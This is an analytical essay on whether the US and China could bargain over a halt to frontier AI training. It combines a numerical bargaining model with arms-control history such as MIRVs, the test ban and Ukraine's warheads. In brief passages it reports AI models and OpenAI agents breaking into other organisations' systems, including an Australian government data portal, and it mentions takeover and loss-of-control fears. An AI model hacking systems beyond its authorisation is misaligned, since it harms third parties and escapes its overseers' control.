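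Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, wanted both countries to stop where they were, without MIRVs or missile defences. He warned that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". (A compute threshold that left research into training methods unrestricted would carry the same risk.) His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on a missile, so 400 of its largest missiles could aim 3,200 warheads at American silos. Smith was about to lead the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), but Nixon forbade him to propose this to the Soviets.

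The delay mattered because a ban would soon be much harder to check. Each country could check a test ban from a distance, because satellites or radar could detect test flights. Once a missile had passed its tests, only on-site inspectors could count its warheads. The Soviets would almost certainly not agree to such inspections, according to a declassified American paper in the National Security Archive. By June 1969 the United States had made seven test flights and planned 21 more over the next year. It finished testing in the summer of 1970.

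Congress wanted a ban on MIRVs, so in April 1970 the administration proposed to forbid testing and deployment but allow production, with inspections. Those terms would have suited a country that had already done much of its testing, and Kieninger concludes that Kissinger chose them so that Moscow would refuse. Moscow proposed to forbid production and deployment but allow testing, with no inspections, which suited a country that had tested nothing. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled Kissinger joking that it was smart to suggest banning "something you don't have and we already do". Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, quotes the joke in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009).

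The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. It allowed the Soviets more launchers, but the White House estimated that the United States had about 5,900 warheads to their 3,700. Kissinger told senators that June that America would stay ahead in warheads throughout the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs of their own. The Soviets began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year. As a result, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could have destroyed America's best land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

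Kissinger had changed his mind by then. In March 1973 he told his chief negotiator that even an equal number of MIRVs on each side would make "a first strike world again". In May he asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the Americans kept theirs, and Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two governments agreed to limit each side to 1,320 launchers with MIRVs.

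A few days later he told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they had avoided MIRVs, and in 1983 he wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that MIRVs had "doomed the SALT approach". William Hyland, who had served on his staff, thought the refusal to ban them had damaged American security.

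Krepon doesn't accept that Kissinger had failed to think it through. Kissinger had written to Nixon in July 1970 about the danger to American missiles once the Soviets had MIRVs too. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon argues that the administration understood the risks and preferred its freedom of action. The administration also had reasons for going ahead. The Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and MIRVs were the only programme the United States had under way, as the administration explained in its *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972). Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, still defended the decision in 1985, arguing that Congress would not have paid for more missiles. Even Hyland doubted that Nixon could have forced a MIRV ban and strict limits on missile defences through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

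The episode supports the claim that a leader is reluctant to limit what it does best, and it shows a leader misjudging how long its lead would last. It doesn't show that the other party's consent is easy to get. The Soviet Union was behind in MIRVs, but it never doubted that they mattered. In 1964 it rejected an American proposal to freeze both arsenals because the freeze would have kept it behind, and it put off serious talks until it had nearly caught up. By 1969 it might have agreed to stop, but nobody knows because Smith never got to ask. The Chinese officials and engineers Mint described, who want to catch up before they consider slowing down, are closer to the Soviet position of 1964.

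Leaders do not always regret such choices. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) argues that the United States did much the same in the next round of talks and succeeded. The START I treaty of 1991 cut the Soviet weapons that worried Washington most and left American high-technology weapons relatively unrestricted. An American official who expects China to fall behind, as the Soviet Union did, could be encouraged by that result.

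### When conviction leads to fear

Some of the people most convinced that AGI is near are asking for a slower pace. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The Center for American Progress reports that Anthropic has also called for AI companies to agree quickly on a legal, effective and checkable way to slow down together. This suggests that being convinced AGI is near does not by itself make people refuse limits.

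The model can accommodate them. A state's estimate of the chance that there is a decisive prize multiplies both the gains and the losses from racing, so conviction makes the decision matter more but doesn't determine it. The decision depends on how likely the state thinks it is to win, compared with how dangerous it thinks the technology is. With the same invented stakes as before, a state that gives itself an 80% chance of winning prefers a mutual halt once it puts the risk of catastrophe above 12%. At a 60% chance of winning, the threshold is 4%, and a state that expects an even race prefers a halt if it sees any risk of catastrophe. Bessent's alarm that China might pull away would therefore be a reason to want a halt, if he thought one was available.

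The calculation assumes that a catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins, and some Americans disagree. "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," Bessent told the congressional committee. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". People who fear a rival's use of AGI will race harder as they become more afraid. Fear that nobody could control the technology weakens the incentive to race, because winning offers no protection from it. One person can hold both fears. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in 2024 that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals, and his company now wants everyone to slow down together.

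American companies and the American government do seem to differ about AGI. Under Biden, senior officials came to worry that AGI might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Several of Trump's advisers reject that premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant the world running on American technology. So the government that resists international limits is partly doubtful about AGI, while two of the companies that ask for limits are convinced of it. If Washington mainly wants to sell American AI to the world, it may care less about warnings of superintelligence than about whether a limit would leave ordinary products alone.

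There are reasons to discount what the companies say. Bessent told the committee that the large laboratories must not be allowed "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain, and a pause for everyone would protect the companies already in front. Both companies paused some training in the summer of 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards. Neither has formally paused to wait for a wider agreement. A frightened company would behave this way if it feared its rivals would carry on without it, but so would a company that only wanted credit for asking for a pause.

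The government's record is also mixed. Despite its talk of China, the administration set up a secret licensing system for advanced models in 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. It used export controls to keep two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and it left Chinese open-weight models exempt from the system. The administration was evidently willing to restrict American companies' release of finished models while leaving their Chinese competitors unrestricted. Stopping a company from training a new model would be a much larger step.

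## The view that both sides must first believe in the danger

On the views discussed so far, China's supposed doubt about AGI is not a serious obstacle to a deal, either because it makes Beijing's signature easy to get or because Washington is harder to persuade anyway. A third view is that this doubt is the obstacle. A government that thinks AGI is far off usually thinks its dangers are far off too, so it has no reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, overrule its own companies and generals, or risk its leader's authority on a treaty. On this view, Washington should want Beijing to become convinced that AGI and its dangers are near.

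Doubt may make light limits easy to agree on but prevent agreement on serious ones. In the model of a mutual halt, the doubtful state would accept a burden of at most 3.5 to have the race called off. If it came to share its rival's estimate of the chance of a decisive prize, and changed no other belief, that maximum would rise tenfold, to 35. The earlier example put the burden of a halt at only 6, but suppose a halt strict enough to work would impose a burden of 30 on the doubtful state. It would then need 26.5 in compensation, more than the 19 its frightened rival could offer. A convinced state in its position would sign without compensation.

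### Restraint out of self-interest

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that governments would restrain AGI for their own sake once they understood it. He was responding to Amodei's 2024 proposal for an allied lead in AI. In an ordinary arms race, he writes, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so both sides would lose, whoever finished first.

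He wants each country to begin with binding safety standards at home, like those for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI tool that met them, and he thinks such tools could do almost everything people now want from AI, from medical research to self-driving cars. AGI would fail the standards until somebody could show, with the kind of numerical guarantee regulators demand for jet engines, that it would stay under control. The standards would cover development as well as sale for the most dangerous systems. Once Washington and Beijing had each adopted such standards, they would have a reason to align their rules and press other countries to follow.

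Neither government would have to pay the other, because neither would be doing the other a favour. But the comparison with drugs is incomplete, because banning an unsafe drug protects a country's patients whatever its neighbours do, while banning uncontrollable AGI leaves the country exposed to AGI built elsewhere. In the model, the convinced state loses 80 by stopping alone. Even if its withdrawal cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, the lower risk would be worth only 25 to it. Stopping alone makes sense for a government that is nearly certain nobody could control the result, because it has no prize to lose. Tegmark is close to that position. A government that put the risk at one in five would want its rival's promise before stopping.

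Scher and colleagues also think the danger would persuade leaders who understood it, but they want an agreement that binds everyone. They wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should change that. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Hearing such estimates is evidently not enough, since they have been public for years and neither government has stopped.

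Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, made a gentler version of the argument in Shanghai in 2025. He said that "people cooperate when interests are aligned" and that no country wants AI to take over (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). He suggested that each country do its own research on keeping AI benign and share what it found. Governments could do this with little sacrifice and still race, so shared fear might well lead to such research without leading to any limit on training.

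Some writers assume that both sides fear AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which is mainly about when such limits should end, supposes that the signatories consider the risk from AI comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. He reasons that leading AI figures in both countries have signed a statement making a similar comparison, and that governments willing to negotiate limits would probably agree with them. The second reason would fail if a government that doubted the danger negotiated to get chips. Finke thinks fear matters because the more strongly a government believes in a danger, the less it minds giving up some control over its own affairs. He credits this with persuading countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept international nuclear inspectors.

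People can doubt AGI and still believe AI is dangerous. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Lu Chuanying notes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. But another contributor, Sun Chenghao, lists loss of control over advanced systems among the risks that neither China nor the U.S. can handle alone, and suggests that the two regard each other as "co-risk bearers". Xiao Qian writes that many experts on both sides have similar worries. All three are scholars, not officials, and they ask for modest steps: more expert talks, joint discussion of safety testing, and better channels for reporting incidents. None asks for a cap on training. This fits a weaker form of the third view, in which general worry about AI is enough to support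 a hotline but not a halt.

### What the Cuban Missile Crisis changed

The best-known case of shared fear leading to arms control is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of it ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher. On 28 October, as the two leaders settled the crisis, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons. Kennedy replied that "perhaps now, as we step back from danger" they could make progress, and he gave priority to a test ban and to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange. Within nine months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

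The United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing a test ban long before the Cuban missile crisis. Moscow proposed one in 1955, and Dwight Eisenhower endorsed the idea in 1957 (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, 2003). In 1958 scientists from both sides concluded that monitoring stations could verify a complete ban, with inspections if needed. Both countries and Britain then held no full-scale tests for nearly three years, while their negotiators argued about inspections. Many people were already frightened of radioactive fallout. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that from the 1950s American officials also saw a ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

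Khrushchev's position changed after the crisis. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered to ban tests in the atmosphere alone, which would need no inspectors. Moscow, which had just resumed such tests, refused to consider anything less than a complete ban. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a limited ban much like the one he had turned down. Fear caused by the crisis probably helped, but protests against fallout had also continued, and we can't separate the two causes by looking at the sequence of events.

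The crisis did not settle the dispute over inspections. The Americans wanted on-site inspections each year because they believed seismic signals alone could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviets answered that each country's own instruments were good enough, according to a declassified American account in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025). In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections, but the Americans wanted more. By the following July he would not allow even one, because he thought inspectors would spy despite American assurances. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and finished in ten days.

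Two leaders who had just come close to nuclear war therefore banned only the tests they could check from a distance, and the superpowers went on testing underground for three decades. Kennedy won his generals' support by promising them an aggressive underground programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese write that ending the visible explosions weakened public pressure for a complete ban. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judges that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of the bomb by making tests much more expensive. A cap on AI training needs inspectors, so it is closer to the failed underground ban than to the successful atmospheric one.

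The test ban helped pave the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2013). The treaty forbade countries without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. India, Israel and Pakistan rejected it, objecting that it did not limit the countries that already had the bomb. The inspections that Finke cited were compulsory only for states that had renounced the weapon, so the United States and the Soviet Union, which had frightened each other in 1962, did not have to accept them. This weakens his inference that fear leads to inspections. The treaty is more like the last stage of Tegmark's plan, in which the two strongest countries pressure all the others, than like a halt that binds the two strongest countries themselves.

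Neither side in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 doubted that nuclear weapons worked. The crisis made both governments more cautious, but it offers little evidence about how a doubtful government might become convinced. With AI, the event that convinced everybody might also be the disaster. Scher and colleagues insist that countries must stop before anyone trains a system capable of catastrophic harm, because afterwards they would also have to police its use. Smaller accidents might be enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA he expects that lethal errors by military AI will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

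If leaders could come to believe in the danger suddenly, it helps to have the terms of an agreement ready. Kennedy and Khrushchev could move quickly in 1963 partly because their officials had spent five years arguing over the alternatives. Scher and colleagues make a similar case for a staged agreement, which would start with confidence-building and transparency and add limits as leaders became willing to accept them.

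### When a trailing state becomes convinced

The model can show how conviction would affect a mutual halt. Suppose the doubtful state, which loses 6 from inspections and forbidden uses, comes to believe that AGI is likely and decisive (p = 0.5) but still thinks a catastrophe improbable (r = 0.02). The other party is the frightened convinced state, which would give up as much as 19 for a halt.

| Newly convinced state's chance of winning, by its own estimate | What racing is worth to it | What it wants for a halt |
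|---|---|---|
| 20% | −35 | Nothing: it gains 29 |
| 50% | −5 | 1 |
| 70% | 15 | 21 |

Before this state came to believe in the danger, it wanted 2.5 to accept a deal. Believing in the danger makes it easier to satisfy if it still expects to lose or thinks the race is even. The deal fails in the last row, where the state wants 2 more than its rival would concede. No deal is possible once the state puts its own chance of winning above 68%, given that its rival puts its own at 80%. Those estimates can't both be right, and the two sides fail to agree, like Fearon's overconfident players.

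Even this deal can survive if the newly convinced state fears a catastrophe. If that state also put the risk at 20%, then at a 70% chance of winning it would gain 24 from a halt. A state certain of victory would want only 6, to cover the costs of the halt itself. With these numbers, convergence ends the mutual deal only when the newly convinced state both expects to win and discounts the danger.

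If both states agree about their chances, whatever one expects to gain from the prize, the other expects to lose, so a halt can benefit the pair only by averting a catastrophe. Suppose that both put the danger at 2% and agree on odds of 80 to 20 in the leader's favor. Each expects to lose 5 to a catastrophe, or 10 between them. The halt costs them 7 together, leaving 3 to share. The leader would want 26 to stop, and the trailing state would pay up to 29. Beijing would then offer the concessions, perhaps including its rare earths. If both thought the danger was zero, no payment could make a halt worthwhile for both.

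Belief in AGI makes secretly breaking a halt far more tempting, but a state that expects to do badly in an open race risks a great deal by getting caught. If it gave itself a 20% chance in such a race, it would cheat only if it thought the attempt had more than a 44% chance of success, compared with 10% for a state in an even race. A state that is frightened enough has nothing to gain from cheating. So belief in AGI may be enough to get a trailing state to sign a halt, but belief in the danger does more to make it comply.

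### What would tell the two views apart

Suppose an American negotiator has alarming test results from a new AI model. If doubt about the danger makes Beijing easier to satisfy, she should keep the results private and seek a deal quickly. If Beijing must be afraid before it will accept serious limits, she should share them. In the bargaining model, the better choice depends on the deal she wants. A doubtful state that becomes convinced of the danger demands more to stop alone but less to join a mutual halt, provided it still expects to lose the race.

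Changes in Beijing's demands as its beliefs changed would therefore be good evidence on whether both sides must first believe in the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders came to think AGI was near while still believing themselves behind. If they then accepted inspectors they had previously refused, or wanted less in return for an equal cap, the case for shared danger would look much stronger. If they refused an equal cap on any terms, those who had urged Washington to hurry would have been right. The case for shared danger would also weaken if Beijing still doubted AGI but agreed to a strict, inspected cap in exchange for chips.

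The talks of 2026 are weak evidence either way, because the two governments have had to agree to so little. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes out-of-control AI agents as a shared worry, after OpenAI acknowledged that its own had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Bessent expected them to compare methods of testing models before release. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks Trump felt free to hold the talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead, which would mean that confidence, not fear, led to them. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An accident that badly hurt both countries would be a harder test, particularly if they then had to decide whether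 to let in each other's inspectors.

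## The view from the doubtful state: leverage or trap

So far, the doubtful state has appeared mainly as a party whose consent others want to buy. Its own negotiator would ask how much compensation it could get, and how badly it would fare if its doubt proved wrong. In the invented example of one-sided restraint, the doubtful state would stop for anything above 2 and the convinced state would give up to 20, so the negotiator would aim for close to 20.

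### What a fallback and patience are worth

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked where two reasonable parties would settle. He listed a few conditions that a sensible settlement should meet, for instance that no other deal would be better for both parties and that parties in identical positions are treated identically. He proved that the only settlement meeting all the conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, each measured against what that party would have without a deal. In the example, a price of 11 gives each state a gain of 9, for a product of 81. A price of 10 would give gains of 8 and 10, for a product of 80.

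A party's fallback is what it would have without a deal, and a better fallback moves the price in its favor. Suppose the doubtful state's companies expect another 6 from products made possible by their next large training runs. The state then needs at least 8 to stop, and Nash's price rises from 11 to 14.

The convinced state also has a fallback, which is to keep advanced chips from its rival. If that cut the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 10%, the rival's promise would be worth only 10 to the convinced state. The rival would give up only 1 by making it, and the price would fall to 5.5.

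Beijing is responding to chip controls by making its own chips, and delay probably helps it. Developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu are already adapting models to Chinese chips, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. A newsletter article, ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, warns that the controls may speed up an independent Chinese chip industry, a drawback that matters more if AI takes a decade or longer to have a major effect. A state that doubts AGI is near expects AI to take that long, so by its own forecast it can wait. American officials who think China is many years behind in chipmaking would dispute how much waiting will improve its position.

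The economist Ariel Rubinstein added waiting to the theory in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two parties take turns proposing a split, and both lose some of what they are dividing each time an offer is rejected. Suppose the convinced state loses 10% of its gain with each round of delay, because it thinks AGI is near, while the doubtful state loses only 2%. They are dividing 18, the difference between 2 and 20. Let x be the doubtful state's share when it makes the offer, and y its share when it receives one.

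When the doubtful state makes the offer, it has to leave its rival as much as the rival would get by waiting a round, so 1 − x = 0.9 × (1 − y). When the convinced state makes the offer, it gives the least that the doubtful state would accept, so y = 0.98x. Solving these equations gives x ≈ 0.85 and y ≈ 0.83. The price is therefore about 17 whichever state makes the first offer, compared with about 11 if the two were equally patient. If the game lets a party walk out, threatening to do so doesn't improve its deal unless walking out would leave it better off than the deal on offer. The doubtful state therefore gains by being slow to agree rather than by threatening to leave.

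Some Americans are openly impatient. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called the next three to five years "the window when AI becomes geopolitically most important", as quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). A Chinese negotiator who read that would have a reason to wait some months. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, describes another source of leverage. If Washington makes its own companies submit their strongest models for review before release, Chinese models will catch up faster, so Washington will want Beijing to adopt similar checks.

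But the doubtful state has leverage only over a party that wants the deal. Trump has opposed limits, and Amodei, who expects a short window, proposed restricting China's chips rather than offering it something in return for restraint. Waiting also hurts the doubtful state if it hopes to receive chips in the deal, since its factories and hospitals go without them while it bargains.

### If the doubt is wrong

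Suppose the doubtful state sells its promise for 11, and the convinced state was right to put the chance of a decisive prize at 0.5. The promise was then worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 200 = 20, so the doubtful state has lost 9. If it had accepted 2, it would have lost 18. If it had bargained patiently and got 17, it would still have lost 3. No price in the range would give it a gain, because the convinced state never pays more than it thinks the promise is worth.

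A higher price gives the seller more room for error. On average, stopping costs it 40 times the true chance of a decisive prize, so a price of 2 repays it only if that chance is 5% or less. A price of 11 is enough up to 27.5%, and a price of 17 up to 42.5%. Officials who accept 2 therefore need to be nearly sure that AGI offers no decisive prize, while those who hold out for 17 can be much less certain. But if the prize does appear, the state that stopped loses 100, far more than a payment of 11 would cover.

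This trap arises only when restraint is one-sided. If its rival really stops too, a trailing state that wrongly dismissed AGI benefits from the halt by accident, because an open race would have been worth −35 to it with the earlier numbers.

The model leaves out several disadvantages of both kinds of deal, including their effect on a state's rank in AI. In May 2026 Geopolitechs collected estimates that put the best Chinese models seven or eight months behind the best American ones. If a state eight months behind stops for two years while its rival continues, it ends up at least two years and eight months behind, and further if the rival's systems speed up its research. A mutual halt would keep it in second place by treaty, just as its companies were closing the gap.

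The doubtful state would also lose skilled people if it forbade work on enormous training clusters. Engineers learn much of this work by doing it, and without it some would change fields and others would move abroad. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that so much of the skill of designing nuclear weapons is unwritten that the weapons could in effect be uninvented if designers stopped for long enough. The United States had a small version of this problem with Fogbank, a material it made for warheads in the 1980s. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had kept few records and most of the experts had left, so it had to relearn the process. Much AI research is public, so an AI programme would probably restart faster than a warhead plant, but it would have to catch up with a rival that had kept working.

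In the meantime, the country's businesses would need AI models. If domestic ones had fallen behind, businesses might want American ones, but they might not be able to get them. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned from places such as China from using its models, wherever in the world those companies are based. He accused Beijing of wanting other countries to depend on China's products while China depends on no one else's.

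MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise American officials to keep export controls and access to American models out of AI talks. That suits the modest technical exchange they have in mind. In a larger deal, it would deny a country that had stopped building its own models what it would need most, which is access to American ones.

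### "You want everyone else to slow down"

Many Chinese officials and scholars don't consider what China could ask for in return for accepting limits, because they think a leading country proposes limits in order to stay ahead. Amodei's September essay fit this view because it urged the industry to slow down and Washington to tighten its controls on China. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

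*Targeting China’s AI*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, described the plan as choking off China first to widen the gap and then offering conditional talks. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told the paper that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Amodei wanted the lead because he thought Chinese dominance would be dangerous, but his critics were right that he sought to widen the gap. He had written that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly".

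Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, put the suspicion more generally in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). He said that when staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down", and that no company will really slow down itself. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer show that the last claim is too strong, though neither company had waited for its rivals.

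Chinese scholars see such proposals as part of a longer history. Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye (2025), of Fudan University, compare American technology policy with four strategies of war: attrition, denial, punishment and the manipulation of risk. They think this policy reaches beyond frontier technology into applied technology and research. If they are right, a country that cares only about applications can't assume that limits will apply only to frontier AI.

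Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also argues on behalf of poorer countries. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) summarises his argument that a few rich economies use their early lead in algorithms, chips and data to sell the technology, write its standards and keep the profits. He wants rules made through the United Nations. Geopolitechs describes a related fear that a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would weaken China's claim to represent developing countries.

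The suspicion has some basis in the history of controls on computing power. Researchers first studied them as a way to prevent anyone from misusing AI, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Washington then applied them to China, beginning with the chip controls of October 2022. Compute thresholds are a central tool in proposals for a halt, but Beijing first encountered compute controls as a sanction.

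The essay also argues that American policy has blocked an international safety regime. That is an overstatement, because the American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 while the controls were in force. But the Chinese delegation spent much of that meeting criticising the controls, and the American side went home dissatisfied.

These objections don't depend on a belief in AGI and would be just as strong if AI were only an important industry, like cars or aircraft. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies gain by making AI look more dangerous than it is. A firm that appears to hold the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", he said, and its valuation rises. Someone who considers AGI remote will naturally look for another motive behind a rival's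 urgent warning and find one in the export controls, so doubt about AGI and suspicion of the rival strengthen each other.

Suspicion can also raise the compensation the doubtful state wants for stopping, which doubt was supposed to keep low. If the state counts being frozen in second place as a loss of 10, whether or not AGI ever arrives, it wants 12 to stop instead of 2. If it counts the loss as 19, it wants 21, which is more than the convinced state would give.

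Amodei's critics were answering a plan for unequal limits, so their objection would be somewhat weaker against an equal cap with chip sales restored. Beijing does not dismiss the danger either. An official standards body warned in September that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning automated AI research that builds on its own results, according to The Business Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The state-owned China Daily described the American executives' proposals as a "coordinated play" to preserve dominance, but the same editorial called for cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

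Lu and Cai (2025) are milder still in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, and see considerable room for joint work on safety, technical standards and preventing the spread of AI weapons. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks, if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

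### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine is the best-known country to have traded away a strategic weapon for payments and promises. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 long-range missiles and several dozen heavy bombers, on paper the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Its parliament had already declared in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, that the country would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons.

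As their worries about Russia grew, Ukrainian politicians realized the weapons were useful for bargaining. In November 1993 parliament approved the START I treaty with a list of conditions and claimed that it obliged Ukraine to give up only 42% of the warheads. Holding out won Ukraine concessions from Russia and the United States. Under an agreement of January 1994, Russia sent fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and cancelled some energy debts. That March, President Bill Clinton promised about $700 million in American aid, half of it for dismantling.

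In Budapest that December, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed a memorandum with the United States, Britain and Russia. The three states promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to seek action from the UN Security Council, but only if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a commitment to send American troops. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. A few years later Ukraine gave Russia eleven bombers and hundreds of cruise missiles to settle gas debts.

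People still argue about whether Ukraine could have used the nuclear weapons it gave up. Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine had no plant for making the fissile material it would need to replace ageing warheads. But it had physical custody of the weapons, a factory that had built some of the missiles, and engineers who might eventually have found a way around the codes. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in Foreign Affairs in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, because nothing else would reliably hold Russia back. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, thinks trying to keep one would have been expensive and would have ruined Ukraine's relations with the West. If he is right, Ukraine was compensated for giving up weapons it could hardly have used.

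Russia seized Crimea in 2014. When Ukraine called for consultations under the memorandum, Russia's foreign minister declined to take part. Vladimir Putin suggested the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. On 19 February 2022 Volodymyr Zelensky asked for consultations again, and said that without them Ukraine would have reason to doubt everything it had agreed in 1994. Russia invaded five days later. Clinton said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in the war because he had persuaded Ukraine to give up the weapons. Ukraine's foreign ministry called the memorandum a monument to short-sightedness on its thirtieth anniversary.

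Ukraine's warheads probably look more valuable in hindsight than they were. Its leaders in 1994 had a collapsing economy and feared isolation, and the fuel did arrive. The part of the deal that failed depended on stronger states keeping a promise twenty years later. China, by contrast, has nuclear weapons of its own and full control of the AI it builds. It would be giving up something it could certainly use, but it would be much harder to coerce afterwards than Ukraine was. Still, Geopolitechs reports that Chinese analysts doubt an American commitment would survive a change of government or a hostile Congress, a worry Ukrainians would recognise.

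### Protections and their price

A cautious doubtful state might ask for compensation in instalments. Instead of 11 at once, the convinced state could deliver 2.2 a year for five years in chips or tariff cuts, and stop if the other side resumed training. But the doubtful state could leave when it changed its mind and keep what it had received, so the convinced state might lose the restraint just when it mattered most. Instalments would also leave the doubtful state dependent on future American governments. Washington licenses sales of advanced chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, as VOA notes, and could refuse the next licence.

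The doubtful state could instead ask for a payment due only if AI proves decisive. In that case it would have lost an average of 0.2 × 200 = 40 because of its promise, so a payment of 40 would insure it fully. The convinced state thinks AI has an even chance of proving decisive, so it would expect to pay 20, the most it is willing to pay. The doubtful state would value the same insurance at 2.

Splitting the payment helps somewhat. With 5 paid now and 20 paid if the prize appears, the convinced state expects to pay 15, and a seller whose doubt proves wrong loses 5 instead of 9. But this insurance uses up the gains from disagreeing, because it pays the seller in the future the seller does not expect. A state that had won a decisive prize could also refuse to make the later payment, much as Russia ignored the memorandum.

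Review dates cost less at the start. If the deal lapsed after three years unless both states renewed it, the doubtful state could reassess the evidence. If its estimate of a decisive prize had risen to 0.3, its price would be 12, as in the earlier example. The convinced state would face a higher price at each review and might lose the limit just as AGI came within reach. It might still accept if it expected to secure its lead within three years, which is a good reason for the doubtful state to insist on shorter terms.

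Review dates help only a state that can tell whether it was wrong, and American companies see their strongest models' test results first. The doubtful state could demand a share of those results. The convinced state would give up some secrecy by supplying them, and it might also lose its favorable deal, because sufficiently alarming results would end the other state's doubt. If both states had to share results, Beijing would hesitate too. Some Chinese experts told Geopolitechs that joint testing could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies.

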